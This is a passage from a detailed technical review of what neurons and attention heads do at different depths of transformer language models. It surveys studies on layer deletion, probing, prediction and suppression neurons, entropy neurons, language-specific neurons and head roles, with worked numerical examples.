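| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into likely next tokens | The prediction becomes more certain, and prediction neurons appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and unlikely tokens | Suppression neurons appear, and MLP layers write larger vectors |

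The study covered models from five families, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the account as a hypothesis.

The idea began with two experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia. In one, Lad and colleagues deleted a whole layer, both attention and MLP, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next layer. In the other, they swapped two adjacent layers, running layer 4 before layer 3, for example. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at picking the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

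Removing the first layer, however, made every model spread its probability over a huge number of tokens. Lad and colleagues conclude that this layer works as an extension of the embedding and prepares each token for the rest of the network. They say it depends only on the current token. This is true of the first MLP layer in Pythia, which runs in parallel with attention, but in GPT-2 the first MLP layer comes after attention and can use earlier tokens. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, though not in GPT-2.

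Deleting a middle layer does little harm, even though these layers may contain the most abstract features. Part of the reason may be that many next words are easy to guess from the last few, but this can't be the only reason, because scores on three benchmarks, including questions from school science exams, followed a similar pattern. Lad and colleagues suggest that several layers contribute to the same result, so the others can make up for a missing one. The experiment therefore shows where a model has spare capacity, but not what any particular layer represents.

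Layer-swapping experiments in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL give some support for a boundary near the middle. Lad and colleagues compared the vectors that each layer wrote before and after a swap. In the layers they assign to feature engineering, an MLP layer moved one place earlier wrote a vector similar to the one that the layer it replaced had written there. From about halfway through the network, the vectors written by neighbouring MLP layers became nearly perpendicular, so MLP layers in the second half seem to do more distinct jobs.

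### Word senses are clearest in the middle

Lad and colleagues also tested directly for meaning, using the Word-in-Context dataset. Each item is a pair of sentences that contain the same word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. For "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", the answer is no. Both contain the token "bank", so the answer has to come from the context.

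They trained a linear probe at each layer on the residual stream at the word in question. In models of several families and sizes, probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. They cite earlier probing studies that found the same pattern for sentiment, whether a statement is true and when events took place.

Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and measured the entropy of each prediction, which is about 15.6 bits if 50,000 tokens are equally likely and 1 bit if only two are. Entropy stayed high through the first half of the network and began to fall around the middle. Information about word sense is therefore already present while the intermediate prediction is still uncertain, though the logit lens may make early layers' predictions look more uncertain than they are.

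Probe accuracy may fall after the middle layers because, by the last layer, the model uses the stream at "bank" to predict the next word, and the sense of "bank" is useful only as far as it affects that word. The sense may also still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect, so the fall doesn't show that the model has lost it. These models process text from left to right, so in "the bank of the river", the stream at "bank" contains no information from "river". This makes the probe's task harder at every layer but shouldn't create a peak.

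### How two labels could hide a peak

The students who labelled neurons for Geva and colleagues could call a pattern shallow or semantic. A neuron near the output could count as semantic even if its main effect was to promote a particular word, as with the last-layer neuron in OLMo-7B that strengthens "again". The texts before a likely "again" end in different words but have something in common, such as an event that has happened before, so a student who saw only those texts would have good reason to call the pattern semantic.

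Suppose that the neurons in three layers of a 16-layer model were divided like this (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Surface pattern | Abstract concept | Likely next word | Total labelled "semantic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 12 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 16 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% |

Neurons for abstract concepts are most common in layer 12, but the share labelled semantic keeps rising after that because the last column combines concepts and likely next words. The original experiment also used just ten neurons per layer, so a modest fall in the last two or three layers would have been hard to detect.

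The same problem affects the finding by Heap and colleagues that autoencoder features in deeper layers are active on a wider variety of tokens. A feature for "a number that counts people" and a feature for "the next word is probably 'again'" are both active on many tokens.

However, two labels can't explain all of the difference between the studies. The students still found mostly shallow patterns at layer 8, the midpoint of the 16-layer model. This may be partly because a probe reads everything the stream has accumulated, including what attention has brought from other positions, while a label describes a single neuron. The middle of the stream can therefore contain a lot of semantic information even if many of the neurons there respond to particular words.

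### The claim that BERT follows a linguistic pipeline

The idea that layers move from form to meaning is older than the work on neurons. In 2019, Tenney et al. and Jawahar et al. trained probes on BERT and proposed that its layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, which handles grammar before meaning. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) recounts how this claim became popular and was then criticized. Penn co-authored one of the main critiques, published in 2022.

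The objection is that a probe may learn the task itself. When a probe labels "dog" as a noun, BERT may have computed the word's role in the sentence, or the probe may have learned from its training examples that "dog" is usually a noun. High accuracy at a layer is therefore weak evidence of what BERT does there. The one-neuron probes for French are less open to this objection, because a probe that only sets a threshold on one neuron can learn very little by itself.

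Liu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring only the geometry of the residual stream. For each token in a text, they computed the cosine similarity between its vector and every token's vector at the same layer, then tested how well a straight line relates these similarities to the vectors' lengths. A token is a magnet if the fit is good. It repels if vectors pointing in a similar direction to its own tend to be shorter, and attracts if they tend to be longer. For example, if three vectors have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to "the" and lengths of 2, 4 and 6, then "the" is a perfect repelling magnet with a strength of −1.

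They measured this in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B, using 100 paragraphs. In early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether the token was a function or content word reached 0.8, then declined with depth. Many magnets changed polarity in the middle layers before a new pattern settled near the last layers.

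To test whether magnets matter, Liu and colleagues used two versions of BERT, one trained to label parts of speech and one trained to judge whether a review is positive. They replaced strong repelling magnets in the early layers and strong attracting magnets in the late layers with zeros. They compared this with removing the same number of random tokens. Without any removal, both versions were over 90% accurate.

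| Layer | Parts of speech: magnets removed | Parts of speech: random tokens removed | Sentiment: magnets removed | Sentiment: random tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 74% | 61% | 78% |
| 2 | 11% | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 85% | 92% |
| 11 | 95% | 95% | 76% | 91% |
| 12 | 90% | 93% | 70% | 90% |

Liu and colleagues see this as support for the view that early layers handle grammar and later layers handle meaning. The layer 2 results fit that view best, since removing magnets there ruined part-of-speech labelling but hardly affected sentiment classification. In layer 1, removing them damaged both tasks. The tasks also differ in more than grammar and meaning, because part-of-speech labelling requires an answer for every word, including the removed function words, while a few adjectives can reveal whether a review is positive.

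The late-layer results for parts of speech are less informative than they look. In layers 10 and 11, accuracy was 94.90% whether Liu and colleagues removed magnets or random tokens. The identical result in all four cases suggests that this version of BERT had few or no strong attracting magnets in those layers, so there was almost nothing to remove.

The late pattern also depends on the task. In a version of BERT trained to find answers in a passage, the words of the answer became repelling magnets in the last layer, while most other tokens attracted. The last layers therefore seem to prepare whatever output the training requires, which isn't quite the same as processing meaning. The removal tests cover only BERT. The study is also about token vectors, so it doesn't show which neurons produce the pattern.

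### Grammar has no fixed place

Neurons for grammar are spread throughout GPT-2 Medium, and in Llama-3.1-8B they are more common in the upper half. If language models handled grammar before meaning, these neurons should be concentrated in the lower layers. Grammar neurons also don't always match textbook categories. In Pythia-6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 8 that responds to passive verbs but also to neighbouring prepositions. A neuron in layer 9 responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones.

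The location of neurons that follow sentence structure also varies between models. In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) built a continuous text from four-word English sentences, each made of two two-word phrases, and a similar text from four-syllable Chinese sentences. They looked for rhythms in each neuron's successive activations. Activations of 2, 1, 0, 1 that repeat with every sentence have a four-word rhythm, while 2, 0, 2, 0 has a two-word rhythm. A sentence neuron has an unusually strong four-word rhythm compared with its rhythm when the same words are in random order, and a phrase neuron has a strong two-word rhythm.

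In the Chinese text, these neurons were concentrated at different depths:

| Models | Where sentence and phrase neurons are most common |
|---|---|
| Gemma, Gemma 2 | Early layers |
| GPT-2 | Middle layers |
| Llama 2, Llama 3.1, GLM-4 | Late layers |

They also varied in number, making up as much as 27% of a layer in Gemma but no more than 4.5% in Llama 3.1. Within each model, sentence neurons and phrase neurons tended to be common in the same layers, so there was no sign that phrase neurons came in earlier layers than sentence neurons.

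A neuron can have a four-word rhythm without representing sentences. If the verb comes at the same place in every sentence, a neuron that responds to verbs will have that rhythm too. Shuffling the words removes both the sentence structure and the verb's regular position, so the comparison can't show which one produces the rhythm. Some of the early neurons in Gemma may therefore respond to a type of word. Even so, the same test gave opposite results for Gemma and Llama, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models share a single order of processing.

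### Concept neurons move during training

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked neurons for concepts through the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers. They chose 200 word senses, such as "house" and "earthquake", and collected English sentences with and without each one. They then machine-translated the sentences into other languages.

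They scored every neuron by its average precision, which is high if the sentences that activate the neuron most are the ones that contain the concept. For example, if the only two sentences about earthquakes rank first and third by how strongly they activate a neuron, that neuron's score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. For each concept and language, they kept the 500 neurons with the highest scores and counted how many were in each layer.

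Before training, the first layer had the most concept neurons. A neuron with random weights can respond to a word such as "earthquake", and sentences about earthquakes tend to contain that word. This concentration in the first layer grew early in training. By step 100,000, the first layers still had many concept neurons, but the number fell to a low at layer 10, rose to two separate peaks in later layers, and was small in the last layer. Later training changed this distribution only slightly.

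A neuron for the English word "earthquake" and a neuron for the concept can both score highly on English text, but comparing languages helps to tell them apart. By the end of training, any two languages shared roughly 83 of their 500 neurons for a concept, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17. The first layers had many concept neurons, but few were shared between languages, so most of them probably responded to words rather than concepts.

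The residual stream changed in a similar way. A probe that predicted the language of a text became less accurate between layers 5 and 14, then improved again towards the output, where the model has to produce words in a particular language. The middle layers therefore have the greatest overlap between languages and relatively little information about which language the text is in.

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested how the neurons affect what the model writes. They took the 500 neurons that best identified "earthquake" in Spanish, set them to their usual activations for that concept and had the model write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, it wrote in Spanish about seismic activity. At step 400,000, it mostly wrote in English, such as "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday", which suggests that the neurons now represented the subject independently of the language.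 Because the test changed all 500 neurons at once, across many layers, it doesn't show how much the shared neurons in the middle layers contributed, or whether any single neuron represents the concept.

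## Late layers: neurons that raise or lower the probability of next tokens

The students who labelled neurons for Geva and colleagues saw only the texts that activate a neuron, not what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues compared the two in a separate experiment. For each neuron, they took the prefix that activated it most and checked whether the next token in the original sentence was also the top token in the vocabulary projection of the neuron's value.

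In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. The match rate rose quickly from layer 11, up to 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A random token from the vocabulary would match about 0.0004% of the time.

That baseline is too easy to beat, because some tokens are far more common than others. If "the" makes up 5% of next tokens, a value with "the" at the top will match 5% of the time whatever its key responds to. Pairing each key with another neuron's value from the same layer would have been a fairer control. But requiring an exact match is also strict, since a value that puts "film" first doesn't count as a match if the text continues with "movie". The actual next token also ranked higher in the projections of later layers' values, even where it wasn't first.

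Geva and colleagues then picked the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, at least one of the neuron's top 50 prefixes continued with the value's top token. These are some of the examples they printed:

| Layer | Value's top token | Top 50 prefixes that continue with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | part | 92% | "owing in large" |
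| 16 | line | 84% | "with one ship of the" |
| 15 | each | 68% | "But when bees and wasps resemble" |
| 12 | jail | 4% | "was sentenced to twenty days in" |

The low rate in the lower layers doesn't show that keys and values there are unrelated, because early layers may represent tokens differently from the output matrix E. Suppose an early layer represents "dog" as (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and E has (0, 1) for "dog". An early value of (1, 0) then gets a score of 0 for "dog", even though it represents "dog".

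In a 2022 follow-up, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues argued that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts, which are sets of related tokens in the vocabulary. On this view, the "jail" neuron might be promoting a concept even on the 48 prefixes that continue with another word, if its value also raises the probability of words such as "prison".

### Finding prediction and suppression neurons from their values

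Gurnee and colleagues refined this claim: late MLP layers promote some sets of tokens and suppress others. They found both kinds of neuron from the weights alone, using the shape of each value's vocabulary projection. For every token, let z be the value's effect on that token's score, minus the average effect and divided by the standard deviation. Then

skew = average of z³

kurtosis = average of z⁴

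Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have effects far larger than the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether those effects are positive or negative. With an invented vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, ten of them years, the numbers come out like this:

| Effect of the value | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the ten years by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 | Prediction |
| Lowers the ten years by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression |
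| Raises half the tokens by 1, lowers the rest by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |
| Small, bell-shaped effects on all tokens | 0.01 | 0 | 3 | None |

GPT-2 Medium has neurons of each type. One raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and leaves other tokens' scores almost unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't, so it helps determine whether the next token starts a new word or continues the current one.

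In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the halfway point. Near the very end, suppression neurons suddenly became more numerous. Five Pythia models, which have separate input and output embedding matrices, showed largely the same pattern, which suggests that GPT-2's use of one matrix for both did not produce it. Lad and colleagues, whose four-stage account relies on these neurons, put the peak for prediction neurons at about 85% of a model's depth.

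*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in newer models, including some looped models, which run one block of layers several times. In most of the looped models, these neurons tend to lie in the coda, the final layers that run only once, but in Ouro they appear in the repeated block. The value used to classify each neuron is the same on every pass, so the count can't show whether the block's role changes from one pass to the next.

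Gurnee and colleagues noticed that one suppression neuron, which lowers the probability of years, surprisingly activates far more often when the next token is a year. They suggest that it activates when a year is plausible but not certain. Suppose the earlier layers give years a total probability of 90% in some kind of sentence, but a year follows only 77% of the time. Lowering the score of every year by 1 changes the odds from 9:1 to about 3.3:1, which is a probability of 77%. The neuron lowers the probability of the correct token in most of these sentences but improves the predictions overall.

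If this is correct, such a neuron responds mainly to the model's own unfinished prediction, as the "again" neuron sometimes does.

### Do these neurons work as an ensemble?

GPT-2 often has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that each neuron imperfectly estimates whether the next token belongs to the set, and that the model adds these estimates up. A majority vote among five neurons that are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

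Lad and colleagues tested this idea on the ending "-ing" by training a probe to predict, from the activations of 32 neurons, whether the next token would have that ending. If the neurons form an ensemble, the probe should do better with all of them than with any one alone. Lad and colleagues see their findings as further support for the idea that several parts of the network contribute to the same prediction.

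The probe is fairly weak evidence that the neurons work as an ensemble. Almost any group of partly informative neurons predicts better together than apart, and the probe's weights are fitted separately, so they may differ from the ones the model uses. A more direct test would be to switch the neurons off, first one at a time and then all together. If they form an ensemble, losing one should have little effect, but losing all 32 should make the model much worse at predicting "-ing" endings.

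In another experiment, Lad and colleagues chose blocks of five layers and ran each layer in a block twice in a row. Repeating layers in the second half of the network made the final prediction more certain, and repeating layers at about 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. These results fit the idea that late layers sharpen an existing prediction, but each repeated layer includes attention as well as an MLP, so the effects may not come from the neurons alone.

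### Entropy neurons

Some late neurons change how confident a prediction is without favouring any particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its value had a smaller direct effect on the token scores than any other neuron's. This was puzzling because training penalised large weights, and a neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction.

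The explanation they propose depends on the normalisation step before the output matrix E, which divides the whole residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the stream has three numbers. "Cat" gets its score from the first and "dog" from the second, while E ignores the third. Leaving out the part of the step that subtracts the average, the calculation is:

| Stream | Root mean square | After division | Probability of "cat" |
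|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 1.83 | (1.64, 0.55, 0) | 75% |
| (3, 1, 6) | 3.92 | (0.77, 0.26, 1.53) | 63% |

Adding 6 to the third number doesn't directly change either token's score, but it makes the stream larger, so the division shrinks both scores and the gap between them. "Cat" still has the higher score.

Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at different levels and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations greatly increased the normalisation factor and the entropy of the prediction but kept the correct next token at about the same rank. A neuron in the previous layer has a value vector pointing in almost the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.89), and raising its activation made predictions more confident. GPT-2 Small has an even clearer pair of opposing neurons.

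These experiments show what the neurons can do when someone sets their activations by hand, but not that the model uses them to express uncertainty in general. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. Vocabulary projection can miss a neuron's effect, since the entropy neuron would seem to do nothing if judged by the tokens it promotes.

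### Enrichment and depletion

Gerstner and Schütze also used the cosine similarities between values and reading vectors to sort neurons into six classes. The method uses only the weights, so it covers every neuron in a model. For each gated neuron, they compared the value with two reading vectors and treated a cosine similarity as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign of the gate's similarity to the value doesn't affect the class.

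| Value compared with w_in | Value similar or opposite to w_gate | Value unrelated to w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose the first number in a two-dimensional stream stands for "the next word is 'review'" and the second for "a verb comes next". A neuron with w_gate = (0, 1) and w_in = (1, 0) has an activation of 1.46 on the stream (2, 1). If its value vector is (1, 0), it changes the stream to (3.46, 1), which strengthens "review". This is conditional enrichment, because it depends on the gate. If its value vector is (−1, 0), it changes the stream to (0.54, 1), which weakens "review" and is called conditional depletion.

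Gerstner and Schütze describe Llama-3.2-3B as typical of their 12 models. A quarter of its neurons had a value that resembled or opposed one of their reading vectors, and in layers 7 to 11 of 28 the share was as high as half. Over 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers had fewer such neurons, and those were often depletion or proportional change neurons. Enrichment neurons are therefore the majority in the early-middle layers only among neurons that pass the similarity threshold. By this measure, most of the model's neurons write something unrelated to what they detect, although many of them have values that point slightly towards w_in.

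A depletion neuron can raise a token's probability, so depletion is different from suppression. One conditional depletion neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B activates when the stream points away from "these" and towards words such as "today" and "nowadays". Its value promotes "these", probably because "these days" would fit. This counts as depletion because the neuron reverses a direction already in the stream, in this case the one against "these". The last-layer "again" neuron is also a depletion neuron, and it sometimes strengthens "again".

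In late layers, enrichment seems to reinforce a prediction the model has already made. A neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B promotes "review" when the residual stream already points to "review", for example at the line break after the description of an e-book. Gerstner and Schütze chose their example neurons because they had clear effects on the vocabulary, so other late neurons may be much harder to describe.

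They suggest that depletion neurons remove leftover features near the end of the model, but they haven't tested this by switching the neurons off. The pattern also doesn't hold in all language models. In GPT-2, neurons whose values oppose their keys are mostly in the earlier layers, and OPT's early token detectors tend to suppress the tokens that activate them. Late depletion may therefore be specific to models with gated neurons.

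### From a plural noun to a plural verb

Neurons at different depths can contribute to the same prediction, such as which verb form agrees with the subject. "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars" with "has", even though "cars" is the noun closest to the verb in both.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced this choice in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying two numbers: how much its activation changes when the subject changes from singular to plural, and how strongly the gap between the two verb scores depends on that activation. If the activation changes by 2 and each unit moves the gap by 0.1, the estimated contribution is 0.2.

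To check such estimates, they kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the others at their average activations. With a refined version of the method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, across four types of sentence. They then read the top examples for the neurons that mattered most in sentences like the one about the secretaries:

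| Word being processed | Layer | What activates the neuron | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "secretaries" | 17 | Plural nouns in several languages | 0.112 |
| "secretaries" | 19 | Plural subjects in English (negative activation) | 0.151 |
| "cars" | 29 | Positions just before a form of "be" | 0.357 |
| "cars" | 30 | English "it"; with a negative activation, various Russian nouns and pronouns | 0.516 |

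At the subject, most of the important neurons are in the middle layers and mark whether the noun is plural. At the last word before the verb, the most important neurons are in layers 29 to 31 and affect which form of the verb the model predicts. Attention has to carry the information about number from the subject to that last word.

The late neurons are harder to describe by their inputs. Another neuron in layer 30 responds at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino". It is probably in this list because such phrases take a plural verb, rather than because they are pairs of surnames.

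Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a similar division in Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model. They narrowed the main route for agreement to one attention head and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They are highly active on plural nouns, but no more active on singular nouns than on words that aren't nouns. The other eight act at the last word before the verb, in layers 14 and 15.

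Yao and colleagues copied the activations of this whole set from a sentence with a plural subject into the matching singular one, and vice versa. This moved the model's verb preference 83% of the way to its preference in the other sentence. Some of the eight late neurons promote the correct verb and others oppose it, much like the prediction and suppression neurons for year tokens. But the ten neurons at the subject appear as early as layer 1, so neurons that respond to noun number aren't confined to the middle layers.

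*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a neuron in layer 13 of Gemma 2B that promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

### Neurons for particular languages

Language-specific neurons also tend to be in late layers, at least in recent models. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) looked for these neurons in four models, using texts in 21 languages. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each language, scaled these frequencies to add up to one, and calculated the entropy. For example, a neuron active on 40% of German tokens, 5% of Dutch tokens and 5% of French tokens has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. Equal shares would give 1.58 bits. Neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific if they are active often enough.

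In Llama-3.1-8B, these neurons were most common in layers 17 to 28, peaking at layers 27 and 28, and rare in the first half. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found a similar cluster in layers 24 to 28 of the instruction-tuned version. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) instead found that language-specific neurons were common in the initial layers, rare in the middle and common again near the output. Gurgurov and colleagues note that earlier work on older models, such as Llama 2 and BLOOM, also found both early and late groups. Whether an early group appears may therefore depend on the model.

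The language of the input can be easy to recover from a layer even if the layer lacks language-specific neurons. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, computed an average vector for each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B and compared it with the average for each language. In the first, middle and last of the model's 16 layers, at least 98% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closest to the average for their own language. Neurons devoted to one language, by contrast, are mostly in the late layers of the larger Llama model.

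Activation frequencies can't show what these neurons are for. In ordinary German text, the current and next words are both German, so a neuron that detects German and one that promotes German words would be active in the same places.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether language-specific neurons influence which language a model writes in by changing the neurons' activations. They asked six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in one language and tried to make the model answer in another. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the usual activations of the neurons for the target language. With the largest set of neurons they tried, Llama-3.1-8B answered in the target language 55% of the time. When they only added activations, it did so 43% of the time. The neurons therefore influence the output language, though less reliably for languages that were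 probably rare in the model's training data.

### Is "semantic" the right word for late neurons?

Geva and colleagues used "semantic" to describe the texts that activate a neuron. The term fits the television neuron in layer 16, whose top prefixes share a subject but no obvious wording. It doesn't fit every late neuron. The "line" neuron in the same layer has top texts such as "one ship of the", and most of them lead to the same word, so a fixed phrase may be enough to activate it. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B whose automatic label is words ending in "un". When the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, this neuron belongs to a group of three that help it answer "Austin". The label describes spelling and doesn't indicate the neuron's role in the answer.

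"Semantic" is a poorer description of what late neurons write. Some values promote a set of tokens with related meanings, but others act on tokens that begin with a space, contain a bracket or are one form of a verb. Entropy neurons favour no tokens. Even when the tokens share a meaning, the model's existing prediction may activate the neuron. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is better described as "active when a year is likely; makes years less likely" than as a neuron about dates or history.

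The evidence doesn't justify relabeling every late neuron from "semantic" to "predictive." The 3.5% match rate is a strict measure, but it leaves most neurons in that model's upper layers without a demonstrated link between the text that activates them most and the token they promote most. The prediction neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe in most detail come from the small share that recur across training runs. Many late neurons could still respond to topics and write features that don't correspond to a clear set of tokens. A late neuron's label should describe its trigger and its effect separately, because neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

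## What attention heads do at each depth, compared with neurons

A neuron can respond to a topic only if attention heads have already brought information about that topic to its position. Researchers have also mapped what heads do at each depth, which gives a second way to check whether language models process surface form in early layers and meaning in later ones.

### What a head computes

Ferrando and colleagues write the output of one head at position i as

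head(i) = aᵢ₁x₁W_OV + aᵢ₂x₂W_OV + … + aᵢᵢxᵢW_OV

aᵢⱼ = softmax(xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d_h)

Here xⱼ is the stream vector at position j, and d_h is the width of the head, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small. The softmax runs over all positions up to i, so the attention weights aᵢ₁ to aᵢᵢ add up to one. The matrix W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them.

Suppose three positions have the stream vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and the head at the third position gives them scores of 3, 0 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If W_OV doubles a vector, the head adds (1.82, 0.18) to the stream. If we replace the first token with one whose vector is (−1, 0) but whose score is still 3, the head adds (−1.82, 0.18) instead. The attention weights are the same in both cases, but the head's output also depends on the vectors at the positions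 it attends to.

An attention head that copies names can promote "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in the next. A neuron can't adapt to the names in a sentence like this, because it has one fixed value vector and can only scale it. A neuron that promotes years, for example, always acts on years. Researchers therefore label a neuron by the texts that activate it, and a head by the positions it attends to and what it copies.

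Unlike a ReLU neuron, a head also can't output exactly zero just because nothing matches, since its attention weights must sum to one. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 Small went to the first token of the sentence, apparently by default. For some heads the figure was above 97%. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that BERT's heads use a separator token in a similar way. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and at words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to this token had little effect on BERT's predictions.

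Some methods for labelling heads resemble those for neurons. For each head, Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences by their largest attention weight. The top sentences for one head in layer 10 contained acronyms such as "AMSA", and the head attended from the acronym back to the part of "Australian Maritime Safety Authority" that supplies the next letter. Most heads had several such patterns, so a label based on the top sentences can be as incomplete for a head as for a neuron. Feldhus and Kopf describe an alternative called MAPS, which projects a head's weights onto the vocabulary to measure how strongly the head maps, for example, countries to their capitals or words to their opposites.

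### Heads in translation models and BERT

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models, concentrating on the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. It has six layers of eight heads, which can look forwards as well as backwards. They defined three roles:

- **Positional:** at least 90% of the time, the head's strongest attention goes to the same relative position, in practice the previous or the next token.
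- **Syntactic:** the head finds a word's grammatical partner, such as a verb's object, at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the most common distance between the two.
- **Rare-word:** the head looks at the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

In one English–Russian model, the best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for a baseline guess. The head that attends to rare words was in the first layer of every model, and it mattered far more to the translation than any other head in that layer. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked one of the two rarest tokens in 83% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word. Rarity is a surface property, so the first layer is a natural place for this head. But not all early heads are local, since the rare word can be anywhere in the sentence.

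Voita and colleagues then trained the English–Russian model further with a penalty on the number of heads. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and heads with one of the three roles were the last to be removed. As heads were removed, some positional heads began to track grammar as well, so a head's role can change when the model has fewer heads.

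BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a guesser that picks the word it attends to most, and scored its guesses for different relations. These are some of the best heads they found:

| Layer | What the head links | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Passive auxiliary and verb ("was eaten") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | A mention and an earlier mention of the same thing | 65% | 52% |
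| 7 | Possessor and thing possessed | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 | Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| 8 | Determiner and noun ("the cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| 9 | Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |

For the grammatical relations, the baseline is the best fixed distance between words. For repeated mentions, it is a search for a mention with the same main word. Linking mentions of the same thing depends more on meaning than any other task in the table, but the best head for it is in layer 5, below the best head for linking "the" to "cat". The table lists only the best head for each relation, so weaker heads elsewhere may do the same job. Even so, the heads don't seem to handle grammar in earlier layers and meaning in later ones.

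Positional heads, which give most of their attention to the previous or next token, were more common in BERT's early layers but also appeared in later ones. Heads that attended to the previous token were in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, and those that attended to the next token were in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6. Some heads in the lowest layers instead spread their attention over the whole sentence, with at most 10% on any one word.

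Positional and syntactic heads are easy to confuse. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) describes a search for heads that link verbs to subjects and nouns to pronouns. The candidate heads turned out to attend to neighbouring tokens, probably because related words in English are often adjacent. Clark and colleagues used baselines to try to rule this out. The baselines do so convincingly for direct objects but less well for particles, as in "give up", where the best head scored 99.1% and always picking the word at a fixed distance scored 91.4%.

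### How far heads look in GPT-2 and other models

Lad and colleagues, who proposed the four-stage account, measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. Early layers gave these tokens a larger share than later layers. Lad and colleagues had predicted this because early layers need nearby tokens to assemble words that are split into several tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, a head in layer 2 carries information from the first tokens of a four-token word to the last. Attention layers also write larger vectors, relative to MLP layers, early in the network.

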